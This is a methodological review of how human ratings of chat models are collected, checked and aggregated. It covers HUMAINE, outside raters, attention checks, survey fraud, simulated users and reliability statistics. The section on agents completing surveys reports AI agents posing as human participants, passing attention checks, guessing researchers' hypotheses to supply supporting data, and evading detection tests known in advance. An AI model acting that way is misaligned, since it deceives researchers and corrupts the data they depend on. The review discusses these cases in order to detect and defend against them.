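Exclusion rules matter just as much. Gordon's team removed conversations where a model failed to respond to two or more messages. That is sensible if the connection was at fault, but if a model often fails to respond, removing those conversations makes it seem better to use than it was. Writing the rule in advance at least prevents anyone from choosing one that favours a particular model.

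### HUMAINE

HUMAINE had participants chat live with models whose names were hidden, on topics the participants chose. Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, report that 23,404 of the platform's participants compared 28 models, a scale few research groups could afford. They recruited people to fill 22 demographic groups in the United States and the United Kingdom, six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation. The groups overlap, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Prolific aimed for about 1,000 people in each group.

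Participants could discuss anything "relevant to your work, studies, hobbies, or daily life". They had to send at least three messages, and each message went to both models. The median conversation had six turns, and the median session took about 15 minutes. Another model checked the messages for low effort, and the researchers removed the few people who received three warnings.

An algorithm chose which two models each person saw. It favoured pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, because many of the 378 possible pairs among the 28 models would be so one-sided that another vote would add little information.

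Participants answered the five questions at the end. They compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust (which included ethics and safety), then chose an overall winner.

Participants sent the same message to both models to keep the two conversations on the same topic. With separate messages, the conversations would soon be about different things if one model gave a short fact and the other a long tutorial. The compromise is that a shared message can suit one conversation better than the other. If model A's response is a question about where the participant lives and model B's is a direct answer, the reply "Leeds" fits only A's conversation. The method also can't show which model takes more effort to use, because participants send the same number of messages to both.

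The study may have included fewer than 23,404 different people. Participants could take part once for each group they belonged to and could return for later rounds, yet the paper's 119,890 judgements make 23,978 sets of five, barely more than one per reported participant. Petrova and colleagues reported 21,352 participants in an earlier version, while Prolific gives the same number for completed sets of answers. If these figures are counts of sessions rather than people, the results are somewhat less certain than they look, because two sets of answers from one person provide less information than sets from two people.

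Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, and the researchers' statistical model, which also weights the results to census data, gave it a 95.6% probability of being the best. Other models' ranks depended on who was judging. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

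Some of this movement is probably noise, since each group had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But noise should affect ethnic and political groups about as much as age groups, so the larger shift by age is good evidence that age matters more than ethnicity or politics. The reason for this is unclear. Older and younger people may want different things from the same conversation, or they may have discussed different subjects.

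The share of ties varied even more. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy, but Prolific suggests that the question didn't apply in many conversations. For example, someone who asks two models for a soup recipe learns little about their ethics. Participants could choose only A, B or a tie, so they couldn't answer "I can't tell". Adding that option would separate the two explanations. Petrova and colleagues propose that future studies use scenarios on sensitive or high-stakes subjects.

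Ties on task performance were also common, rising from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest, possibly because both models often answered the question. In an automated analysis of the transcripts, GPT-4.1 classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and judged that 92.6% had achieved their purpose. When both models succeed, people have to choose an overall winner on something else. This may often have been communication style, which had far fewer ties, at 17% to 20%.

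Petrova and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied only two countries and didn't recruit by gender, education or social class. The conversations were short and in text only, so the study couldn't show whether a model gets worse over a long exchange. They didn't control task difficulty, and their five questions may have missed qualities such as humour, creativity and empathy.

### HUMAINE since the paper

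Prolific keeps adding models to the HUMAINE leaderboard, and Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro. The news coverage shows how easily people can misread such a ranking. According to VentureBeat, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for trust, ethics and safety 69% of the time across demographic subgroups, which a model could do with a small lead and many ties. But the article's headline, *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing*, sounds as if 69% of people trusted the model.

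Bhatia (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, an article on Prolific's website, that the leaderboard had 54 models by July 2026. More than 2,000 people tested OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models within a day of their release. Terra, which OpenAI designed for everyday business tasks, entered in 27th place, the cheaper Luna in 36th, and Sol, built for the hardest reasoning work, in 38th. Three Google models and Claude Fable 5 remained well ahead of them. Each new model had about 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia considers enough to place it in a tier but not to fix its exact rank.

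GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional once the benchmark corrected for length. Its low position on HUMAINE is consistent with that result, because fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations include a request for technical help and few participants give the models difficult tasks. In 199 direct comparisons between Terra and Sol, 74% of the participants who had a preference on task performance chose Terra. People who rejected GPT-5.6 models often complained that the answers were brief. HUMAINE runs models at their default settings and doesn't equalise the length of their answers, so we can't tell how much better Sol would have done if it had written more.

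The July ranking is the latest that Prolific has described in detail, and newer models will have changed it. Prolific doesn't keep its own pages up to date. The index of its rankings, Prolific's *Leaderboards*, still listed 27 HUMAINE models in November 2026. According to the leaderboard's home page, Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the participant pool now extends to Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa, though the 22 groups are still American and British.

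### What an outside reader lacks

HUMAINE's ratings all come from the people who had the conversations. Many studies instead show transcripts to outside raters, which lets researchers use experts and have several people judge the same conversation to see how much they disagree. Only one person had the conversation, so nobody else can give a first-hand rating of it.

An outside reader knows only what the user typed, not what else the user wanted. Siro and colleagues describe a user who asks for a light but thought-provoking film, similar to *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The system suggests *The Matrix*, which seems plausible until the user replies that they wanted a film by Christopher Nolan. In other cases, the user has already seen the suggested film.

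In the main study, 84 crowdworkers rated 100 film recommendations from 0 to 100. Some saw only the request and the recommendation, while others also saw the user's reply. Seeing the reply reduced the median rating for usefulness from 70 to 56, but the median for relevance only from 71 to 65. Workers who didn't see the reply scored the two qualities similarly, apparently because they assumed that a film that fitted the request would also be useful.

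Two experts also rated how satisfied the users were. The correlation between their ratings and the crowdworkers' usefulness ratings rose from 0.55 without the reply to 0.66 with it. This suggests that the reply helped, but nobody asked the users themselves, so the study can't show that the workers came closer to the users' own opinions.

Siro and colleagues also report that the reply helped workers agree about unclear requests, but the evidence for this is weak. Workers who didn't see the reply had above-median disagreement about the usefulness of roughly 50 recommendations. When workers saw the reply, disagreement was below the median for 22 of these, but we would expect about 25 if disagreement in the two versions were unrelated. Overall agreement on usefulness hardly changed (kappa was 0.59 without the reply and 0.56 with it).

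In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers hold 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, half about an emotional experience and half about a factual topic such as the piano. To vary the style, they told the model to match the user's way of speaking, told it to differ, or gave it no instruction about style. Users then rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the model's style was to their own. For 96 of the conversations, three outside readers answered the same questions, trying to judge as if they were the user.

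Users who felt the model spoke like them liked the conversation more, with correlations of 0.75 in the emotional conversations and 0.67 in the factual ones. The same person gave both ratings at the same time, so a halo effect may account for part of the correlation. Outside readers' ratings of similarity were almost useless for predicting users' ratings, with correlations of −0.28 and 0.01. Their ratings of how much the user would like the conversation were only a little better, at 0.14 and 0.35.

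In one conversation, a user wrote rather formally about preparing a tax return, while the model said things like "Ah, cutting it close, huh?" The user gradually became more casual. The outside readers rated the similarity at 4.33 out of 5, and the user rated it at 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the readers noticed how alike the two sounded by the end, while the user remembered having to adapt. This is only a guess, since nobody asked the user, but readers can't see that kind of effort in a transcript.

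The study is small, and the outside readers barely agreed with one another, scoring below 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When three readers disagree that much, their average can't closely match anyone else's opinion, so the low correlations don't prove that every outsider would do as badly. Readers did better when rating the model's consistency, which depends less on taste. In the factual conversations, those ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with how much users liked the conversation, compared with 0.35 when readers tried to judge the users' liking directly.

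A researcher who has to use outside raters can ask them about things visible in the transcript and show them the user's next message, if there is one. Having users write down what they want before they start chatting, and giving raters that note, would also help. If outside raters judge satisfaction, the researcher should collect users' own ratings for at least some of the conversations and compare the two.

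In Prolific's HUMAINE Health project, members of the public use models for their health and judge them, and practising clinicians check the advice from the same models. The clinicians differ from these users in both their training and their stake in the advice, and either difference could lead them to disagree. Showing the same conversations to members of the public who didn't take part in them would help to explain any disagreement.

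## Are the answers from attentive people, and could a model replace them?

A rating is useful only if a person read the output before giving it. Researchers can't watch participants who work at home for pay, so they add checks and discard the answers that fail them. Some studies discard a seventh of their participants and others nearly half.

### Careless answers

The most common problem is a real, eligible participant who doesn't read the material. The usual check is a control item, or attention check, that is easy for anyone who has read it. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, a psychology study that recruited 509 American adults, participants saw two lines of text and had to type only the highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capitals. The researchers excluded the 69 people (14%) who got it wrong or left it blank. They also asked participants whether their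 data should count, and none said it shouldn't.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, excluded far more people. They suspected that language models overuse certain words because of the tastes of the people whom companies pay to choose between outputs during training. Companies often hire these annotators in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 Prolific participants there, 90% of them in Africa. Each was to judge 20 pairs of scientific abstracts. The abstracts in each pair were similar in length and content, but one had more of the words that the chat version of Meta's Llama model overuses.

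Two control items had an instruction in the middle of the text to click the left button. Juzek and Ward also timed participants, and estimated the minimum time needed to read a text as 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character. For an item of 1,400 characters, about two 100-word abstracts, the minimum is 35 seconds. To allow for skimming, they discarded only ratings made in less than 40% of the minimum time, which is 14 seconds for this item. If someone was too fast on five or more items, they discarded all of that person's ratings.

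They dropped 11 people for completing fewer than ten items, 158 for failing the control items and 18 for speed. This removed 47% of the participants, which they say is in line with previous work, and left 213.

The paper says the 158 participants "failed to correctly answer both" control items, which probably means that they got at least one wrong. If it meant that they got both wrong, there would have been about 632 careless participants in a sample of 400, because someone clicking at random has only a one-in-four chance of missing both. If it means at least one wrong, the same calculation gives about 211 careless participants, of whom about 53 passed by luck. Anyone who always clicked left would also have passed. Using more control items, with correct answers on both sides, would reduce both problems.

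The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. If the 187 excluded people had chosen it 47.3% of the time, the full sample would have shown no preference. The 52.4% result is also statistically significant if all 4,039 ratings are independent, but they may not be, because each person gave about 19. A second analysis allows for repeated ratings by the same person, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50%. The same figures put the share about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

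### Whom the checks remove

Removing careless answers reduces noise, but people who fail the checks may differ from people who pass. An instruction buried in a scientific abstract is probably harder to notice on a phone, or in a second language. One of Juzek and Ward's explanations for the overused words is that annotators skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as signs of quality. If so, by removing people who failed the checks, they may have lost the participants most likely to show the preference.

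The bias can be worse when the output makes people careless. Suppose half the participants rate a long letter from 1 to 7 and the other half rate a short one. Of those with the long letter, 60% read it and give it a 6, while 40% skim it and give it a 3, for an average of 4.8. Everyone with the short letter reads it and gives it a 5. The short letter wins narrowly, but if the researcher excludes the people who skimmed, the long letter wins by a full point. In a study of effort, excluding them also removes one of the results, which is that 40% of people skimmed the long letter.

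Researchers can reduce this bias by placing control items before participants see any output. They can also report the result with and without the exclusions, and say how many people each rule removed from each group.

### Ineligible and practised participants

Some people read carefully but aren't who they say they are. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how psychologist Leib Litman found social networks where people share ways of getting into paid surveys. On Facebook, people were buying and selling worker accounts for Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's crowdwork platform. Some apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English.

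Platforms respond with identity checks. According to Prolific's *Methodological justification pack*, the company invites 13% of the people on its waiting list to apply, and 55% of those pass, so about one in fourteen gets in. Applicants submit an identity document and a live video selfie, and Prolific looks for people with multiple accounts. These checks make it harder to lie about age or country. Researchers can test a participant's claim about a dispute with a landlord by asking what the landlord deducted money for, then asking again in different words a few pages later.

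Practised survey-takers may be honest and attentive, but they have seen so many control items that they know to look for them, so passing one is weaker evidence that they read everything else. They may also have compared dozens of chatbots for pay, and may judge them differently from occasional users. Admitting only people with a long record of approved work can make this worse, because it selects for practice. It is better to ask participants how many similar studies they have done and check whether the experienced ones give different ratings.

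### Answers written by a model

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a Prolific pilot study in which 45% of participants copied text, pasted it, or did both on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were plainly not human ("I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do"). Copying alone is weak evidence of language model use, because a person may copy a question to translate it. But the paper also cites a crowdwork study in which up to 24% of people used a language model after the researchers had asked them not to.

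Estimates of how many participants use AI to answer depend heavily on whether they come from self-reports or detection. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports that 34.3% of people in one Prolific sample from 2024 said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Prolific's *Setting standards for authentic human data collection* describes an internal audit that flagged only 0.99% of participants for AI-generated responses.

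If participants mostly click, pasted text affects the reasons they give more than their ratings. But they can also ask another chatbot which of two answers is better and click on the one it picks, which no check on typed text will detect. In a live chat, a participant can use another model to write their messages, so the researcher studies a conversation between two models.

Blocking paste and asking people not to use models both help somewhat, according to Rilla and colleagues. But blocking paste is awkward in a study where a tenant would naturally paste the landlord's email into the chat.

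Software that looks for pasted answers can also flag honest people. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* gives a false-positive rate of 0.6% for the company's check. If 10 of 1,000 participants paste in model-written text and the check catches all of them, it will also flag about 6 of the other 990, so more than a third of the people it flags will be honest. Prolific says that 98.7% of flags were correct in its tests. With the same false-positive rate, a study could match that only if at least 31% of its answers were model-written.

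### Agents that complete whole surveys

An automated agent can take a survey with no human help. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one and published the results in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. It also adjusted its answers to fit the person it was playing. It gave the right capital for 95.5% of American states when playing someone with a postgraduate degree, but only 30% when playing someone who hadn't finished high school.

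Attention checks are a poor defence against models. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks for inattentive people, and that models follow instructions well. Westwood also found that the agent could guess a researcher's hypothesis and produce data to support it. In a comparison of two chatbots, such an agent might favour the one the researchers seemed to expect to win.

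Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood overstates the danger. They distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey once someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains a platform account without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated only the second, and he withheld his code, so others can't test it. PNAS rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. The distinction is still a good one, although a verified participant can pass an identity check and then let an agent complete the study.

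A study funded by Prolific looked for AI agents on 13 platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve of the platforms, but around 16% of 400 from the other, MTurk. In testing, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.4%. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't verify the tool. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots did better than people on most of the same measures. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, thinks the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

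The best independent evidence comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, in which Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried twelve detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, which made those tests useless. Five tests worked well, which checked for signs such as unnaturally regular typing, superhuman knowledge and obedience to instructions that people couldn't see. Every commercial agent working alone failed at least one of the five.

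| Source of participants | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific did best, but the samples are too small to separate it reliably from the next three platforms or from the people tested in person. Some failures will be people who pasted text or looked things up, but the flagged responses still changed the results. The MTurk sample rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than the in-person sample did (2.33 against 0.86), but without the flagged responses the gap shrank to 1.22 against 0.85 and was no longer significant. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

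One agent escaped detection every time, but its designer knew all the tests in advance. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That expense helps protect surveys, but the protection will weaken as models get cheaper. Typing behaviour was the most effective single test, so a live chat gives researchers more to check than a study in which participants only click. Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) lists simpler warning signs, such as impossible completion times and dozens or hundreds of responses arriving in a very short period.

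### Prolific's guarantee

Under its "100% Human Guarantee", Prolific offers researchers twice the cost of a submission, in credits for future studies, if an AI agent gets past its sign-up checks and into their study. The company says the bot check it uses to find such agents was 100% accurate in its own testing.

Prolific's *100% Human Campaign Terms and Conditions* limits the guarantee to studies built with the survey software Qualtrics. The only evidence Prolific accepts is a "low authenticity" flag from its own bot check. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that fool the check, submissions that the check rates as "mixed", or chatbot text pasted in by a person. Prolific's decisions are final.

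Prolific also advises against using the bot check in studies that require assistive technology, because it may falsely flag people who use it. The same could happen to someone using a screen reader in an ordinary study. If a researcher excludes everyone the check flags, the study may lose the people who could say whether a chatbot works with a screen reader.

### Models in place of participants

If a model can pass for a participant, researchers might save money by openly using one instead. That could work for predicting a group's average rating, but reproducing what one person experienced is much harder.

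*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the better evidence on how well a model matches average human ratings. It tests whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 marks each answer against a list of faults. To check its marks, the researchers had 468 Prolific participants judge 900 answers using similar instructions, with about five people per answer. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the participants' average, but only 0.320 between individual participants and the average of the others.

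The model did better partly because one person's score reflects haste, mistakes and personal taste, which tend to cancel out in an average. The participants were also outside raters rather than users. A language model had written the requests, and the participants applied a rubric, which LLM judges already do fairly well. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the participants as the final authority, and when they read the disagreements themselves, they tended to side with the model.

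A model can also predict the average rating correctly but miss how much participants disagree. If half of them rate an answer 2 and the other half rate it 6, a model that predicts 4 gets the average right but misses that half of them are unhappy. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* reports that simulated answers can vary less than real ones, so this is a practical concern.

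*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared real and simulated users. In the study, 146 people held 2,124 conversations with chatbots about travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill, and a language model played the user in another 1,856. Simulated users gave the top mark for practicality in 99.7% of their conversations, while people gave it in 59.1%. Simulated users also promised to follow the chatbot's advice 96% of the time, compared with 14% for people.

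The conversations weren't identical, and people used a wider range of chatbots, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in quality. But outside annotators who read the simulated conversations gave only 82.8% of them the top mark for practicality, so the simulated users were too generous even about their own conversations.

GPT-4o also gave higher ratings than the participants when it was used as an outside judge. It rated the advice as highly actionable in 96% of the conversations with real people, while those people considered it fully practical in 59%. Advice can be actionable without being practical, as when a travel plan has clear steps but the person can't get the time off.

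*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test models that operate a web browser. In each test, GPT-5.6-terra played one of 44 invented people, requested a task and rated the result from 1 to 5. Two human annotators rated 990 results on the same scale. Each matched the simulated user's rating exactly about 37% of the time, and they came within one point of it 78% and 80% of the time. Two raters choosing numbers at random would be within one point 52% of the time, so the 78% and 80% figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

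The annotators agreed more with another copy of the model that, like them, judged from the outside (weighted kappa of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user (0.37 and 0.44). Neither comparison shows how satisfied a real user would be, because the people making the requests don't exist.

In 138 of the failed tasks, the simulated user had asked for a draft or a chance to review it, and the browsing model correctly stopped before submitting anything. The simulated users rated these results 3.69 on average, then 1.86 after learning that nothing on the website had changed. Li and colleagues explain that the simulated user still had the original instruction to submit. A person who had asked for a draft would be unlikely to be upset that nothing had been submitted.

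Li and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that replaced simulated customers with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the real ones, and gave more complete information at the start. Tests with simulated users may therefore miss how hard it is to find out what someone needs. In an Oxford medical trial, results with simulated patients also did not predict how real people would do.

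Models can help find confusing questions before a pilot, or score more outputs with a rubric once researchers have checked the models' scores against people's. They are least useful for measuring the effort a task takes, since a simulated tenant doesn't spend fifteen minutes shortening a letter. They are also poor at predicting one person's satisfaction, as Wang, Guo and colleagues found in their study of Chinese-language conversations.

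## How consistent are the ratings, and how do they become a result?

People who read every word of an output can still disagree about it. Researchers need to know how much they disagree, because this determines how many raters each output needs and how small a difference between models a study can detect.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) measures how much raters disagreed about 200 written conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Of the 124 participants recruited on Prolific, 117 remained after attention checks. Each participant read nine of the conversations, plus a deliberately poor one as a check, and rated 18 qualities of each from 1 to 5. Every conversation received four to eight sets of ratings.

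The 18 qualities come from CRS-Que, a questionnaire that Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) validated with two chatbots, one for exploring music and one for buying a phone. It is meant for people who have used the chatbot themselves. In the version that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) print in *Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, the rapport item is "The chatbot cared about me" and the humanness item is "The chatbot behaved like a human".

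Müller and colleagues instead gave the questionnaire to outside raters, who had to imagine being the person looking for a film. Both speakers in every conversation were human, including the "chatbot", so a rating for humanness is hard to interpret and the results for the social qualities may not apply to real chatbots.

### Why agreement looked like zero

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between outputs. Müller and colleagues first estimated it with a simple model that divides the variation into differences between conversations and everything else. For 17 of the 18 qualities, the reliability of a single rating was 0.00, as if people had answered at random. When they fitted a fuller model that also estimates how strict each rater is, it rose to 0.30 for satisfaction and accuracy, 0.28 for usefulness, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness.

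They explain the zeros by saying that people agreed about which conversations were better, but the simple model couldn't detect this because some people were stricter and gave lower ratings to everything. Strictness adds noise, but it can't explain the zeros. Suppose 30% of the variation comes from the conversations, 20% from strictness and 50% from everything else. The fuller model's reliability is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50), or 0.30. The simple model combines strictness with everything else, so its reliability is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70), which is also 0.30.

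The zeros are more likely to come from a problem in fitting the simple model. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a reliability as low as 0.06, by the researchers' calculation. Krippendorff's alpha for satisfaction was 0.28, even though it also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. The figures from the fuller model are therefore more believable, though still low.

Modelling each person's strictness does help if the researcher then subtracts it from their ratings. In the example above, this would give a reliability of 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375.

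### Averaging several raters

Averaging makes ratings more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. Let r be the reliability of one rating, and set the total variation to 1. Real differences between outputs then account for r and noise accounts for 1 − r. Averaging k people's ratings leaves the real differences alone and divides the noise by k, so the reliability of the average is

r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

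This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Müller and colleagues had the equivalent of 5.14 raters per conversation, which gives a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction. Rearranged, the formula gives k = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R)), the number of raters a study needs for a target reliability R.

| Quality | One rater | About five raters | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 10 | 21 |
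| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 | 15 | 32 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 23 | 51 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 30 | 66 |

Müller and colleagues follow a guideline under which reliability below 0.50 is poor and above 0.75 is good. With five raters, none of the 18 qualities had good reliability. Getting thirty raters for each of the 200 conversations would take about 670 participants. At the study's rate of £3.75 each, that would cost about £2,500 before the platform's fees.

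With enough people, even weak agreement produces a very stable average. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports on 80 trained raters who marked language learners' speech. For fluency, it gives one rater's reliability as 0.371, while the average of all 80 has a reliability of about 0.98.

Researchers who don't know r can estimate it in a pilot. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, suggests starting with 12 raters and using the formula to work out how many more the study needs. If the average of their ratings has a reliability of 0.70, reaching 0.80 takes 1.7 times as many raters, or 21 in all.

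The formula assumes that the extra raters are as reliable as the first ones and make independent mistakes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five LLM judges from different companies and treats the result as an upper limit, because the judges aren't interchangeable. The formula also can't correct a mistake that every rater makes. For example, thirty outside raters may agree closely about how satisfied a user was and all be wrong.

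Low reliability also limits how closely another measure can match the ratings. If errors are independent, the correlation between the two can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. For one person's satisfaction rating in this study, the limit is √0.30, or about 0.55. An LLM judge that correlated at 0.50 with single ratings would be close to that limit, and one with a much higher correlation might be reproducing errors in the ratings. Müller and colleagues rightly object to benchmarks that treat one person's rating as the truth.

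The advice to avoid relying on a single rater is sound for scoring individual conversations, but not for comparing the averages of two models. Suppose r = 0.30 and a researcher can afford 1,000 satisfaction ratings per model, each from a different person. Ten ratings of each of 100 conversations give the model's average a standard error of 0.061 standard deviations, while one rating of each of 1,000 conversations gives 0.032. The second design roughly halves the standard error because it samples ten times as many conversations, although a single rating gives little information about any one of them.

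### One impression or several?

Müller and colleagues also checked which qualities rose and fell together across the 200 conversations. Thirteen of the 18 formed three groups. Satisfaction, trust and the two questions about future intentions formed the most closely related group. The second group contained control, adaptability and attentiveness, and the third contained accuracy, usefulness, ease of use, understanding, response quality and transparency. The groups were also related to one another, which the researchers interpret as a strong halo effect.

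Some of the overlap is probably real. A well-chosen film is also a useful suggestion, and it gives the recipient a reason to be satisfied. This can't be separated from a halo effect in the study, because nobody varied one quality while keeping the others the same.

An experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues comes closer to doing so. They had 100 Prolific participants use a ChatGPT-based system to find books and jobs, and gave half of them a ready-made opening prompt. The prompt raised ratings for explainability, adaptability, ease of use and transparency, but its effect on accuracy depended on whether people were looking for books or jobs. If participants had been reporting one overall impression, the ratings should have changed together. With 18 questions, one of these differences could easily be due to chance, but people who have used a system seem able to judge at least some of its qualities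 separately.

The five remaining qualities in Müller and colleagues' study were humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and interaction adequacy (how easy it was to tell the system what one liked). The researchers conclude that these are distinct from general quality and worth keeping. But they also had the five lowest reliabilities, and noise weakens correlations. Even if humanness and satisfaction were the same thing, their reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.69 would limit the correlation between their ratings to about 0.53, assuming independent errors. The five qualities may be distinct, or they may only appear so because raters were guessing.

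For outside ratings of this kind, it makes sense to ask about satisfaction and usefulness and drop most of the other questions, as Müller and colleagues suggest. The money saved can pay for more raters.

### Agreement about pairs of answers

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pairwise comparisons are more consistent. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and then writes an answer based on them. In the study, 420 Prolific participants compared answers on 65 search topics. Half of the answers were written by people and half by GPT-4o. Five participants judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions, such as which answer covered more aspects of the topic and which was better overall.

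Average agreement was only 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers then used a program that estimates each rater's competence from how well they agree with others, and removed roughly the least competent quarter of raters. This raised agreement to 0.41. Setting aside 290 pairs on which people had mostly failed to reach a majority raised it to 0.48.

Both steps select for agreement, so they would raise alpha even if the people removed had read carefully and simply had unusual tastes. A researcher deciding how many people to recruit should plan for an alpha nearer 0.19 than 0.48.

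Three of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs without a majority and couldn't agree either, with an alpha of 0.03. Even careful raters will disagree when two answers are almost equally good. Low agreement can therefore mean that the outputs are similar, and the same raters might agree well about a more varied set.

The study also collected ratings of single answers on a four-point scale. After the same correction for competence, agreement (alpha) on these was 0.21, about half the figure for pairs. We would expect this gap if differences in raters' strictness cancel out when they compare two answers, but there were only 47 single answers, and alpha isn't strictly comparable between a four-point scale and a choice between two answers. Popp and colleagues found a rating scale cheaper than pairs, but each of their participants rated all the texts.

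Gienapp and colleagues found less sign of a halo effect than Müller and colleagues did. Judgements of an answer's breadth and detail correlated at 0.57, while judgements of its breadth and how easy it was to follow correlated at only 0.18. Raters agreed with each other to a similar extent on all three qualities, so noise doesn't explain the difference. They apparently distinguished what an answer covered from how it was written. The comparison format may have helped them do this, but the study also had fewer questions and used finished answers instead of conversations.

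### From comparisons to a ranking

Counting wins is a poor way to rank models if some faced stronger opponents. HUMAINE matched models of similar strength, so a good model might win only slightly more often than a mediocre one. Petrova and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which estimates each chat model's skill from all the comparisons at once and allows for ties.

Let η be model A's advantage over model B, which is mainly the difference between their skills, and let ν be a number that sets how common ties are. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

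A wins: e^η ÷ Z  
Tie: ν ÷ Z  
B wins: e^(−η) ÷ Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, which makes them add up to 1. Suppose A has an advantage of 0.3 and ν is 0.22. Then e^0.3 is 1.35, e^(−0.3) is 0.74 and Z is 2.31. A wins 58% of the comparisons, ties 10% and loses 32%. Leaving out ties, A wins 1.8 times for each loss. That ratio is always e^(2η), because η raises A's chance and lowers B's.

The study estimates ν separately for each question. Participants chose a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, which implies a ν of about 3.7 for two evenly matched models. With the same advantage of 0.3, A would win 23% of comparisons, tie 64% and lose 13%. A still wins 1.8 times for each loss, but far fewer comparisons have a winner, so the researchers need more participants to estimate the advantage equally well.

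Petrova and colleagues turn these probabilities into points, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. In the 58–10–32 example, A would average 0.63 points per comparison. A model's score is the sum of its expected points from one comparison with each of the other 27 models, so an average model scores 13.5. A model with an advantage of 0.3 over every opponent would score about 17.

The calculation gives each model one overall skill score per question, adjusted for who is judging but not for the subject of the conversation. If one model is better at recipes and another at tax, their ranking will depend on how many participants asked about each.

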